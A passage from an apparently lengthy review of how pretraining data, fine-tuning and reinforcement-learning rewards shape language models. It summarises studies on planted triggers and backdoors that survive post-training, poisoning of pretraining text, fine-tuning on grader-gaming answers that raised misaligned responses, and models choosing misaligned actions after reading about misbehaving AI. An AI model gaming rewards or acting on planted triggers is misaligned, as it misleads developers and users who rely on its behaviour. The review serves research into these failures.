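More clean text can even make matters worse. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show this with a harmless example in *Homeopathic Learning*. They fine-tuned two small chat models on 600 requests from a user called Michael for the name of a bird, each answered with an obsolete name from an 1838 book. Afterwards, when "Michael" asked general questions, at most 10% of the answers read as if someone from the nineteenth century had written them.

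Then they added 20,000 similar requests from users called James and Alice, with bird names that are still in use. The share of nineteenth-century answers to Michael rose to 72% in one model and 77% in the other, but stayed low for other users. (An AI model judged the answers, and the researchers found it rather lenient.)

If it sees only the old names, a model could learn to answer either all questions about birds this way or all of Michael's questions this way. Training favours the first, which has little effect on conversations about other subjects. The modern answers to James and Alice rule out the first and leave the second, which applies to everything Michael asks.

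Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model. The fraction of the unwanted trait that appears in ordinary conversations containing the trigger is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of bad and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the bad ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 bad examples on their own give $L \approx 0.03$. Another 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raise it to 0.76, whereas unrelated ones leave it at 0.03.

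The effect also appeared with more worrying behaviour. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers that gamed a grading rule, all given under the same unusual instruction. With that instruction in the prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, up from 4.3% before fine-tuning. When only a fifth of the training examples were bad and the rest were clean, the figure was 15.7%. Under a normal instruction, the rate stayed at about 4%.

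Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned small models on artificial data and did not test pretraining. In most earlier studies, clean data either weakened planted behaviour or had no effect on it. But Clarke and colleagues' results show that a developer can't always judge a batch of training data by testing it alone, because its effect may depend on the rest of the training set.

### What later training can reach

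The idea that post-training repairs the damage has been in doubt since at least 2020, when *RealToxicityPrompts* asked whether a language model can ever "forget" toxic pretraining text. Further pretraining made the models less likely to write toxic text unprompted, but some prompts still led them to produce it.

Post-training seems to repair unwanted behaviour to different degrees depending on where it appears. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), planted comments in public discussions made models favour one of two named entities. A model with 65 million parameters preferred the promoted entity 73.9% of the time, compared with 55.3% without the comments. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the difference from 18.6 points to 7.4, so about 40% of the effect remained. In models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15% remained.

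Backdoors show the opposite trend with model size. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that behaviour planted during pretraining survived clean post-training, and more strongly in larger models, though their largest had only 4 billion parameters. A likely reason for the difference is that a general preference affects answers to ordinary questions, which fine-tuning can change, whereas clean fine-tuning examples never contain the backdoor's trigger and so don't correct the behaviour it sets off.

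### Toxic text that makes a model easier to correct

Toxic language should be a better case for post-training, because it isn't hidden behind a trigger. In fact, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that some toxic text in pretraining makes the later correction work better. (This is Kenneth Li, not the Li of DataComp-LM.)

Their argument starts from how a network stores concepts. It seems to represent many of them as directions in its internal activity, and because it has more concepts than dimensions, some of the directions overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, with length 1, its entanglement is

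$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

A value of 0 means that the direction is independent of all the others, and 1 means that it is identical or exactly opposite to another concept's direction. In a tiny network with four dimensions and twelve patterns to learn, the rarest patterns were the most entangled, but they became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of them. If toxicity is rare in the training text, its direction may overlap with those of harmless concepts, in which case suppressing toxicity would damage those concepts too.

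To test this on real text, the researchers trained copies of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on roughly 20 billion tokens of C4. For some copies, they added enough 4chan posts to make up between 5% and 25% of the training text. Simple classifiers that read the activity of the model's attention heads (the parts that carry information between tokens) recognised toxic text about one percentage point better in the 25% model than in the clean one. The average gain was small, but more heads in the 25% model allowed especially accurate classification, and the main correction method uses only the best heads.

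The method, called steering, shifts the activity of 30 attention heads away from the toxic direction while the model writes. Li and colleagues compared it with other methods on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. Each pair of toxicity scores below lists ToxiGen first, and lower scores are better. The loss on ordinary web text shows how much each method reduces the model's general ability.

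| Correction | Toxicity, clean pretraining | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 31.2 | 49.5 / 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 / 31.0 | 29.1 / 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Fine-tuning on good responses | 39.3 / 28.0 | 37.6 / 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference tuning | 38.9 / 29.7 | 27.5 / 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 24.8 | 16.3 / 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
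| Strong steering | 19.8 / 13.3 | 2.6 / 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan data was clearly more toxic than the clean model. After any of the corrections it was less toxic, though the difference was small with fine-tuning.

Strong steering gave the 4chan model the lowest toxicity scores but raised its loss substantially, to 3.23. Medium steering of that model is a fairer comparison with strong steering of the clean one, because the losses were almost equal (2.85 and 2.88). In that comparison, the 4chan model scored far better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3), so its trade-off between toxicity and loss was better overall, but not on both benchmarks.

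Steering worked best when about 10% of the training text was toxic, and larger shares made the steered models more toxic again. Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant, so the models with toxic text were trained on more text in total, which may explain part of the gain. But the large improvement with preference tuning is hard to attribute to a tenth more text.

An earlier and broader study, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023), also found drawbacks to removing toxic text. The researchers trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered text. As mentioned earlier, toxicity filters made the models less toxic but worse at recognising toxicity. The filters also made them worse at answering questions in most subjects. The researchers fine-tuned every model on the same labelled examples before each of these tests, but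 the labels did not make up for what the filter had removed.

Filtering for quality had the opposite effect. The models did better on the tests but wrote more toxic text. A good book can contain a lot of abuse and violence, and of all the sources Longpre and colleagues examined, books scored highest for toxicity while also being high in quality. A developer who removes the most toxic documents therefore loses some of the best prose.

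### Deleting bad examples or explaining them

Deleting harmful text can weaken a model's ability to refuse harmful requests, as well as its ability to recognise insults. *Safety Pretraining*, whose warning tokens came up earlier, also compares several ways of treating unsafe text when pretraining a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The researchers rated web pages for safety and trained one model on only the safest. All the models went through the same kind of safety training afterwards.

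At that point, all the models rarely complied with harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school maths problems, which have nothing to do with safety. Afterwards, the model pretrained on ordinary web text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, nearly four times as many as before. The model pretrained on only the safest pages complied with even more, 43.8%.

Adding rewritten versions of the unsafe pages, which explained the dangers, brought the figure down to 33.6%. Adding conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests lowered it to 25.1%, and adding texts on why such requests are wrong lowered it to 20.0%. The model seems to have needed examples of bad requests together with good responses to them. (Warning tokens and the search procedure that avoids them reduced it further, to about 8%.)

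*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) found a similar benefit from safety text near the end of pretraining. After identical post-training, models whose last 500 million pretraining tokens were about safety lost less of their tendency to refuse than models trained on ordinary web text instead. On one set of unsafe requests, the measure of lost refusals was 35.7 for the models trained on safety text and 51.2 for the others. A single pass through the 219 million distinct tokens of safety text did as well (35.3), so the benefit didn't depend on repetition.

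### Text about misbehaving AI

The web contains many stories about machines that deceive people and seize power, as well as research papers on how that might happen. A model that predicts what an "AI assistant" would do could learn from them that AI assistants misbehave. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on text that differed only in its content about AI.

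One model was trained on data with most text about AI removed. Two others were trained on data with added synthetic documents in which an AI faces a difficult choice and behaves either badly or well. These documents made up about 1% of the training tokens. Each test question described such a choice and offered two actions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

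| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI helped, which suggests that how the web portrays AI affects how a model behaves. But adding good examples helped much more, and the benefit extended to questions for which the researchers had written no documents. Adding bad examples had a smaller effect, which did not extend to those questions.

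Post-training reduced these differences but did not remove them. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had read about well-behaved AI. The model trained on extra documents about bad behaviour ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that the extra examples may have made the behaviour easier for post-training to target, as Li and colleagues found with toxicity. But when the bad examples came only near the end of pretraining, the model could remain more misaligned even after post-training.

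Good examples also worked when they were added late in pretraining. After post-training, models made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time if the examples had been added throughout pretraining, and 15.2% if they had been added only in the last 1%, which used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. The good examples lowered average scores on general benchmarks by two to four points.

The implications for a capable agent are less clear. Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task, and the post-training included no reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues also had enough compute for only one run of each kind.

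### What a model should recognise and what it should not know

Work on dangerous knowledge supports removing harmful text, whereas the findings above might support keeping it and teaching models how to respond to it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They tested the models on questions whose answers are fairly harmless but indicate whether a model has learned the more dangerous material.

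When the models had to rate each possible answer separately, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense hardly changed. The missing knowledge was also hard to restore, even with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas earlier safeguards added in post-training usually failed after a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid the post-training safeguard that O'Brien and colleagues used for comparison, but did not affect the filtered models. This durability matters most for models that anybody can download and modify.

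The filter used less than 1% of the compute needed for training. The larger drawback is lost text, because the strictest version removed every document containing at least two words from a list, which came to more than 8% of the pretraining documents. Many of these must have been harmless biology, and standard benchmarks may not measure everything a model fails to learn without them.

Filtering also offers no protection when somebody supplies the missing text. Filtered models answered well when given a scientific abstract that contained the answer, so a model with a search engine may be able to use knowledge it never learned. The post-training safeguard limited this, but no combination of defences withstood both extra fine-tuning and text in the prompt.

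O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the dangerous facts with false ones, but the documents containing the false facts brought no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores. Slocum and colleagues showed that consistent documents can implant a false belief, and O'Brien's team suspects that its own documents did not tell a coherent story.

They distinguish knowledge from propensities, or tendencies to behave in a certain way, to explain why filtering works for biology but can backfire for toxicity. A laboratory fact is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that never reads them is unlikely to work it out. Being abusive or agreeing to a harmful request takes no such knowledge. A model can pick up insults from novels, news reports and arguments about football, so deleting the worst pages leaves it able to be abusive while removing many of the clearest examples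 of what to avoid.

This explanation is still a hypothesis, but a later study supports the part about knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens about an unwanted subject instead of whole documents. The method became more effective as models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, a filtered model was about as good at the subject as an unfiltered one trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute. Quality filters lose their advantage as compute grows, but this filter is meant to make the model worse at something. The filtered models also learned to refuse questions on the subject better than unfiltered ones, so they could evidently recognise what to refuse without training on the dangerous details.

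The results of Tice and colleagues fit the distinction less neatly, because removing text about AI did improve an attitude, although good examples improved it more. For abuse, manipulation and bad conduct by AI, it is probably better to keep a moderate amount of the text and add many examples of good responses. For instructions that could help somebody make a weapon, it is better to remove the text before training.

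Some people have legitimate uses for dangerous knowledge, such as vaccine research. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company which controls access to its model could train it without the hazardous text and supply that text in the prompt only for trusted users. A company has no such control over a model that anyone can download.

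## What reinforcement learning inherits from the pretraining text

Post-training can't always remove what a model learned from the text it was trained on, and it may also be unable to add what that text left out. Reinforcement learning with a verifier can make a good answer more likely only if the model sometimes writes one, and how often it does so at the start depends largely on the text it has learned from.

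### Sixteen attempts at a problem

A common algorithm called GRPO has the model attempt each problem several times. In its simplest form, it gives attempt $i$ an "advantage" equal to its reward minus the average of the group:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Here $G$ is the number of attempts, and $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one of 16 attempts is correct, it has an advantage of about 0.94 and each of the others has about −0.06. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

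When each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is $1-(1-p)^{16}$. That is about 56% if $p$ is 5%, but only 1.6% if $p$ is 0.1%.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measures how many successful groups a model needs before it picks up a new behaviour. The study trained small models from scratch on puzzle games in which a key usually opens a chest. Sometimes the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work, so it is best to switch tools after two failures. A training run had a 50% chance of learning to switch if about 35 groups were expected to contain a winning switch. If the same number held for the example above, a model with a 5% success rate would need about 63 groups, or 1,000 attempts, and one with a 0.1% success rate would need about 2,200 groups, or 35,000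 attempts. The 35-group threshold is specific to this game and training method, though.

They also varied how often the pretraining games showed the switch. When it appeared in one decision out of 23, 21 of 30 runs learned it. When it appeared in one out of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did. In those cases reinforcement learning kept rewarding the key, which cut the small probability of switching by a quarter to a half. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs did learn the switch at the 1-in-232 level. A behaviour that is rare in the pretraining text therefore takes much more training to learn by reinforcement, but it is not necessarily impossible.

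### Good habits with wrong answers

The behaviours that matter most may be general working habits. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025), two models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, learned to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores and had identical reinforcement learning, but Qwen ended up solving about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

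Qwen already tended to check its results and to backtrack when an approach failed, while Llama rarely did either. Gandhi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama on solutions that showed these habits and then repeated the reinforcement learning, after which Llama did about as well as Qwen. When the solutions were the same length but filled with placeholder tokens, Llama stayed at 30–35%, so the extra length did not explain the improvement.

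They then tried a set of solutions that all had the right habits but reached wrong answers. Llama improved as much as it had with the first set, which included correct solutions.

This supports part of the case for keeping text with errors in it. A page on which somebody tries a method, notices a mistake and starts again can be useful even if the final answer is wrong, and a filter that checked only the answers would remove it. The verifier can separate right answers from wrong ones later. But the solutions were not typical of mistakes on the web, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written them specifically to show the habits. The result is a reason to keep careful attempts that fail, but it is little evidence about menus or gibberish, and no evidence about confident falsehoods that no verifier will check.

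The habits were also uncommon in the two collections of mathematical web pages that Gandhi and colleagues examined. They used a model to pick out pages that showed the habits and a control set of pages that didn't, then had it rewrite both sets as questions with worked reasoning. Each set came to 8.3 million tokens. After further pretraining on the first set, Llama again matched Qwen in reinforcement learning, while the control set brought only a limited improvement. The successful method therefore still relied on filtering and rewriting data, but it selected pages for how the writer reasoned rather than whether the writer was right.

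A model can reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used only eight maths problems for reinforcement learning. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters reached its highest reward after 55 training steps and gained 10.8 points on a separate maths test. A Qwen model half its size, with extra mathematical pretraining, took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points. Llama's reasoning often did not support its correct answers, and it seems to have memorised the eight problems. It generalised better after fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, and further pretraining on maths strengthened the effect. Fine-tuning on final solutions alone did not work. Some other studies report gains even from random or wrong rewards, which also suggests that much of the improvement comes from what the model could already do.

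### One style takes over

Reinforcement learning can change the share of each writer in the mixture described earlier. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are in a style that is right 40% of the time, and the other 70% are in a style that is right 20% of the time. If each round of training made the model imitate only its correct answers, and accuracy within each style stayed the same, the more accurate style's share would rise to 46% after one round, 77% after three and 93% after five.

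*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of takeover in models whose entire pretraining text the researchers had chosen. They trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical documents mixed with up to three sets of solved problems. Two of the sets, TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, give solutions as code in recognisably different formats, and the third, OpenMathInstruct2, gives them in ordinary language. They then used reinforcement learning on school maths problems and tracked which format the models' answers followed.

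A small model trained on all three sets wrote almost all its answers in the TinyGSM format by the end of its first pass through the problems, and most of its gain in accuracy came at the same time. The format that took over was not always the most common one at the start. In one run, TinyGSM took over even though 62% of the initial answers looked like OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% like TinyGSM.

The models usually settled on their most accurate format, as in the simple calculation above, but there were exceptions. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the number of times OpenMathInstruct1 appeared in pretraining, the model settled on that format even though the model's answers in the TinyGSM format had been more accurate, and overall accuracy dropped. The larger model, trained on all three sets, moved to ordinary language, which had been its rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM.

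This is mildly encouraging for people who want to keep poor text, because reinforcement learning may suppress a bad style learned in pretraining. But the exceptions show that it can also suppress a better style, and the amount of each kind of text in pretraining can affect which one it suppresses. The pretraining mix also had a much larger effect than reinforcement learning. On a harder maths test, five models with a billion parameters each scored between 4.8% and 34.6% before reinforcement learning, depending on the mix, and reinforcement learning then added between 4 and 10.4 points.

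### Which mathematical text prepares a model

*OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that three sets of mathematical web pages differed greatly in how well they prepared a model for reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a separate copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20 billion tokens from each set, then gave every copy the same reinforcement learning.

Before reinforcement learning, the Llama copies trained on MegaMath-Web-Pro and its larger successor, MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max, were only slightly ahead of the copy trained on FineMath-4plus, but afterwards they were far ahead. The FineMath copy ended up barely better than the original Llama given the same reinforcement learning, and its answers grew until they hit the length limit, often repeating the word "Solution".

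Wang and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the text. Repetition is unlikely to be the reason, since 20 billion tokens is only about two passes through FineMath-4plus. They built their own set, MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max, by selecting pages with a classifier and then using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to clean up the wording, so the rewriting may have mattered as much as the selection.

Tests before reinforcement learning can miss such differences. Models trained on 70 billion and 100 billion tokens of the larger set had similar scores before reinforcement learning, but the model trained on 100 billion did better afterwards. *PRISM* (2026) reports a similar benefit from mathematical and other specialised training in the middle stage. Reinforcement learning applied directly to four base models brought limited and often unstable gains, and two of the models still scored near zero on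 competition problems. When reinforcement learning followed the middle stage, the gains were large and steady.

### Variety first, quality later

*OctoThinker* started from a finished Llama model, whereas Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, trained four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 1 trillion tokens each. One model was trained only on a general mix of good web text, mathematics and code. For the other three, a fifth of the tokens came from solved problems: a large, varied set of uneven quality, a small set with long, careful solutions, or both combined. All four models then had the same fine-tuning on the small set. Only the model trained without solved problems and the one trained on both sets went on to reinforcement learning.

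| Solved problems in pretraining | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 | 37.9 |
| Small, careful set | 55.0 | 37.3 | – |
| Large, varied set | 64.1 | 46.7 | – |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 | 56.7 |

The tests became harder after the first stage, so the scores are comparable only within a column. Variety helped most in pretraining. Adding the careful set to the varied one made no difference at first but raised scores by about 4 points after fine-tuning. Doubling the first model's fine-tuning raised its score only to 34.0, still below that of every model that had been trained on solved problems earlier.

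Quality mattered more in fine-tuning. The three models whose pretraining data included solved problems averaged 45.0 after fine-tuning on the careful set and 31.5 after the varied one, although the varied set made them better at following instructions. Poor data appears to harm fine-tuning more than pretraining, and these scores are better evidence of that than the token-cleaning results are.

Reinforcement learning did not close the gap between the two extreme models in Akter and colleagues' table. The gap was 21 points before reinforcement learning and 19 points after it, on slightly different tests. They write that the advantage of early reasoning data grows at every stage, but the table doesn't really show this for reinforcement learning.

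The comparison is also an imperfect test of variety against quality. To fill a fifth of a trillion tokens (200 billion), the careful set's 1.2 million examples would have to average about 167,000 tokens each. The model must have read them many times, so some of the apparent advantage of variety may come from less repetition. The varied set also consists of solved problems, so its quality, though uneven, is very different from that of a raw web crawl.

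### How much exposure is enough

Charlie Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, measured how much of each skill a model needs from pretraining for later training to build on it. (This is not the Zhang of the chess study.) They used models with 100 million parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens of artificial maths problems. The problems set the same calculations in different stories, such as ones about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Pretraining covered one kind of story at every level of difficulty, up to 20 arithmetic operations, but the other only in the easiest problems, which had two. Reinforcement learning then used both kinds equally, at all levels.

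Reinforcement learning failed to transfer the model's skills to the second kind of story when such stories made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining text. At 1%, it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations. The model evidently needed to learn the vocabulary and the simplest steps in pretraining, but could learn to combine them during reinforcement learning. The failure at 0.1% may have been partly due to too small a budget, as with the locked chests.

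A second experiment varied the difficulty of the problems used for reinforcement learning. During pretraining, the model had seen problems with up to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on these problems made it more reliable, but given 128 attempts at each, it solved no more of them than before. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which it could already solve occasionally, also enabled it to solve more problems with 15 to 20.

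Zhang and colleagues also split a fixed amount of compute between reinforcement learning and more next-token training on problems with 11 to 14 operations. On the hardest problems, a combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. Text and rewards therefore seem to contribute different things to the model, and using all the compute for reinforcement learning is wasteful even when the goal is reasoning.

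### Raw and filtered text after reinforcement learning

These results don't show whether raw or filtered text better prepares a model for reinforcement learning, because filtering can raise or lower the share of useful text. Suppose worked reasoning makes up 0.1% of a raw pool. A filter that keeps 13% of the tokens, including all of the reasoning, raises that share to nearly 0.8%. A filter that discards rough working as poor writing could lower it to almost nothing.

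No 2026 study seems to have applied the same reinforcement learning to models trained on a raw pool and on filtered versions of it. The closest is *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal and colleagues, 2026), which began with a billion-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens of carefully chosen text. Adding 10 billion tokens heavy in mathematics and reasoning substantially increased the model's gain from reinforcement learning on competition problems. A model four times larger, trained on the original text, scored better overall but did not gain more from reinforcement learning. These results favour adding relevant text, but they don't show the effect of cleaning, because both mixtures were already clean.

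Loss is not a reliable substitute for testing models after reinforcement learning. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that loss on held-out examples and success within many attempts both predict results after reinforcement learning better than the score after fine-tuning does. Bansal and colleagues likewise found that models which solved more problems within a given number of attempts before reinforcement learning generally did better afterwards. But *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) found that mixing pretraining text into reinforcement learning lowered the loss on such text while making reasoning less accurate in most comparisons. The raw pool of Mohri and colleagues did better mainly on the loss on ordinary text, so its advantage has not been tested after reinforcement learning, where models now learn much of their reasoning.

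## How much error can the rewards in reinforcement learning contain?

Rewards contain errors too. A verifier may reject "1/2" because the answer key lists "0.5", and a test suite may pass a program that fails on untested inputs. The argument for keeping errors in pretraining text doesn't apply here. A model pretrained on a web page that names Copenhagen as the capital of France learns to predict that sentence on similar pages, and "Paris" can remain the most probable answer elsewhere. But if the model is rewarded for answering "Copenhagen" because the answer key is wrong, training makes it more likely to give that answer.

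Pretraining teaches a model to reproduce the frequencies in its text, whereas reinforcement learning makes whichever answer gets the most reward on average more likely, until the model gives hardly any other. This helps if the errors are random, because a verifier that misjudges 30% of answers by chance is still more likely to reward a right answer than a wrong one. The same process does harm if the answer key is wrong, because the wrong answer is then rewarded every time.

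### One wrong score among four

The usual version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $\sigma$ (here $\bar r$ is the group's average):

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Suppose a model answers 17 × 24 four times, and only the first answer, 408, is right. The table shows the four advantages when the verifier makes no mistake and when it makes one.

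| Answer | No mistake | Verifier accepts 398 | Verifier rejects 408 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | +1.73 | +1 | 0 |
| 398 | −0.58 | +1 | 0 |
| 418 | −0.58 | −1 | 0 |
| 428 | −0.58 | −1 | 0 |

If the verifier accepts 398 (a false positive), training pushes the model towards 398 as hard as towards the right answer. If it rejects 408 (a false negative), all four rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. A false negative does more harm when several of the answers are right, because the rejected one then gets a negative advantage.

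### When noise slows learning and when it reverses it

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what such mistakes do over many groups. Let TPR be the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and FPR the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Their difference is

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

If the model's answer to a problem is wrong with probability $p$, the average reward is

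$$\bar r = (1-p)\,\text{TPR} + p\,\text{FPR} = \text{TPR} - Jp$$

A right answer earns TPR on average, which is $Jp$ above this. A wrong answer earns FPR, which is $J(1-p)$ below it. After division by $\sigma$, the gap between the two expected advantages is $J/\sigma$, and in the simplest case the probability of a wrong answer changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

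where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma = \sqrt{\bar r(1-\bar r)}$. Everything except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. When $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out. When it is zero, the rewards say nothing about which answers are right. When it is negative, wrong answers take over.

A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has $J = 0.7$. On a problem that the model gets right half the time, the average reward is 0.55, $\sigma$ is about 0.50 and the gap is 1.4, compared with 2 for a perfect verifier. The model therefore learns in the right direction at about 70% of full speed. If the verifier instead accepts 50% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, $J = -0.1$ and the gap on the same problem is −0.2. Wrong answers then gain probability at about a tenth of the speed at which they would lose it with a perfect verifier.

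Rad and colleagues tested both cases, among others. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs and deliberately corrupted the test results. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of new problems.

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $J$ | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
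| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results support the prediction about direction. They are weaker evidence for the paper's other claim, that any positive $J$ eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect verifier. The runs stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisy runs still behind, and Rad and colleagues take no position on where longer runs would end. Many developers add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. According to the same theory, training then settles at a balance between the penalty and the reward, so noise lowers the final accuracy as well as slowing training.

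With $J = -0.1$, the collapse was much faster than the formula suggests. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing model wrote answers that exceeded the length limit, which the software scored as zero whether or not they were right.

The two rows with $J = 0.3$ show that false positives harm training more than false negatives do. Rad and colleagues link this to how quickly the last errors disappear late in training, but that part of their theory implies that the verifier with no false negatives should do better. Their main formula explains the result better. For a problem that the model gets wrong 87% of the time, $J/\sigma$ is about 1.6 if the verifier makes only false negatives and 0.7 if it makes only false positives.

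### Large gains from coin tosses

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that a model improved greatly when a coin toss decided each reward, even though $J$ is then zero and the model should learn nothing. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had a lot of extra pretraining on mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. Rewards for correct answers raised its score by 29.1 percentage points, rewards for matching a wrong answer by 24.1, and coin tosses by 21.4. Llama and OLMo models gained little from wrong or random rewards, and some got worse.

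Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to a habit from pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math often works through a problem by writing Python code, although it can't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% of the time when they didn't. During training with spurious rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to about 90% or more.

Random rewards could favour this habit because of clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far an update can change a token's probability, often to 20% in either direction. If a token has a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping limits only decreases. Tokens that were already likely therefore tend to become likelier. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead describes clipping under random rewards as mainly changing how varied the model's answers are.

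In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen had probably been trained on the test questions, which is a simpler reason to doubt the gains. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. From that alone, it completed 54.6% of the questions word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On a newer benchmark, Qwen completed none of the questions.

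Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the pretraining text. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on them. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones quickly ruined the model. Much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 also came from the way the researchers asked the questions. Qwen scored far lower when they used its official chat format, and training largely brought it back to the score it could reach without the format.

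If the model already knew the answers, it is odd that it needed training to give them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Ordinary filters are unlikely to prevent this, because a web page with a maths problem and a correct solution is good text by the usual standards and does harm only by making a later test meaningless.

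Shao and colleagues' own results also support this. On AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, random rewards raised Qwen's score by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the model, rewards other than the true answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. In the abstract of a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect any real improvement in ability.

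Contamination can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems. They compared two versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into midtraining, which uses more carefully chosen text. In 16 pairs of runs, they trained both versions on the same answers with the same coin-toss rewards. When the earlier version had written the answers, the best run of the later version rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. The earlier version never finished above 9.5%.

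However, the average gain of the later version was only 4.5 points. One run gained 66.5 points, so the other 15 must have gained less than half a point on average. A developer would need correct answers to find out which run had succeeded. Random rewards can evidently bring out an ability a model already has, but very unreliably.

### Wrong labels that were right

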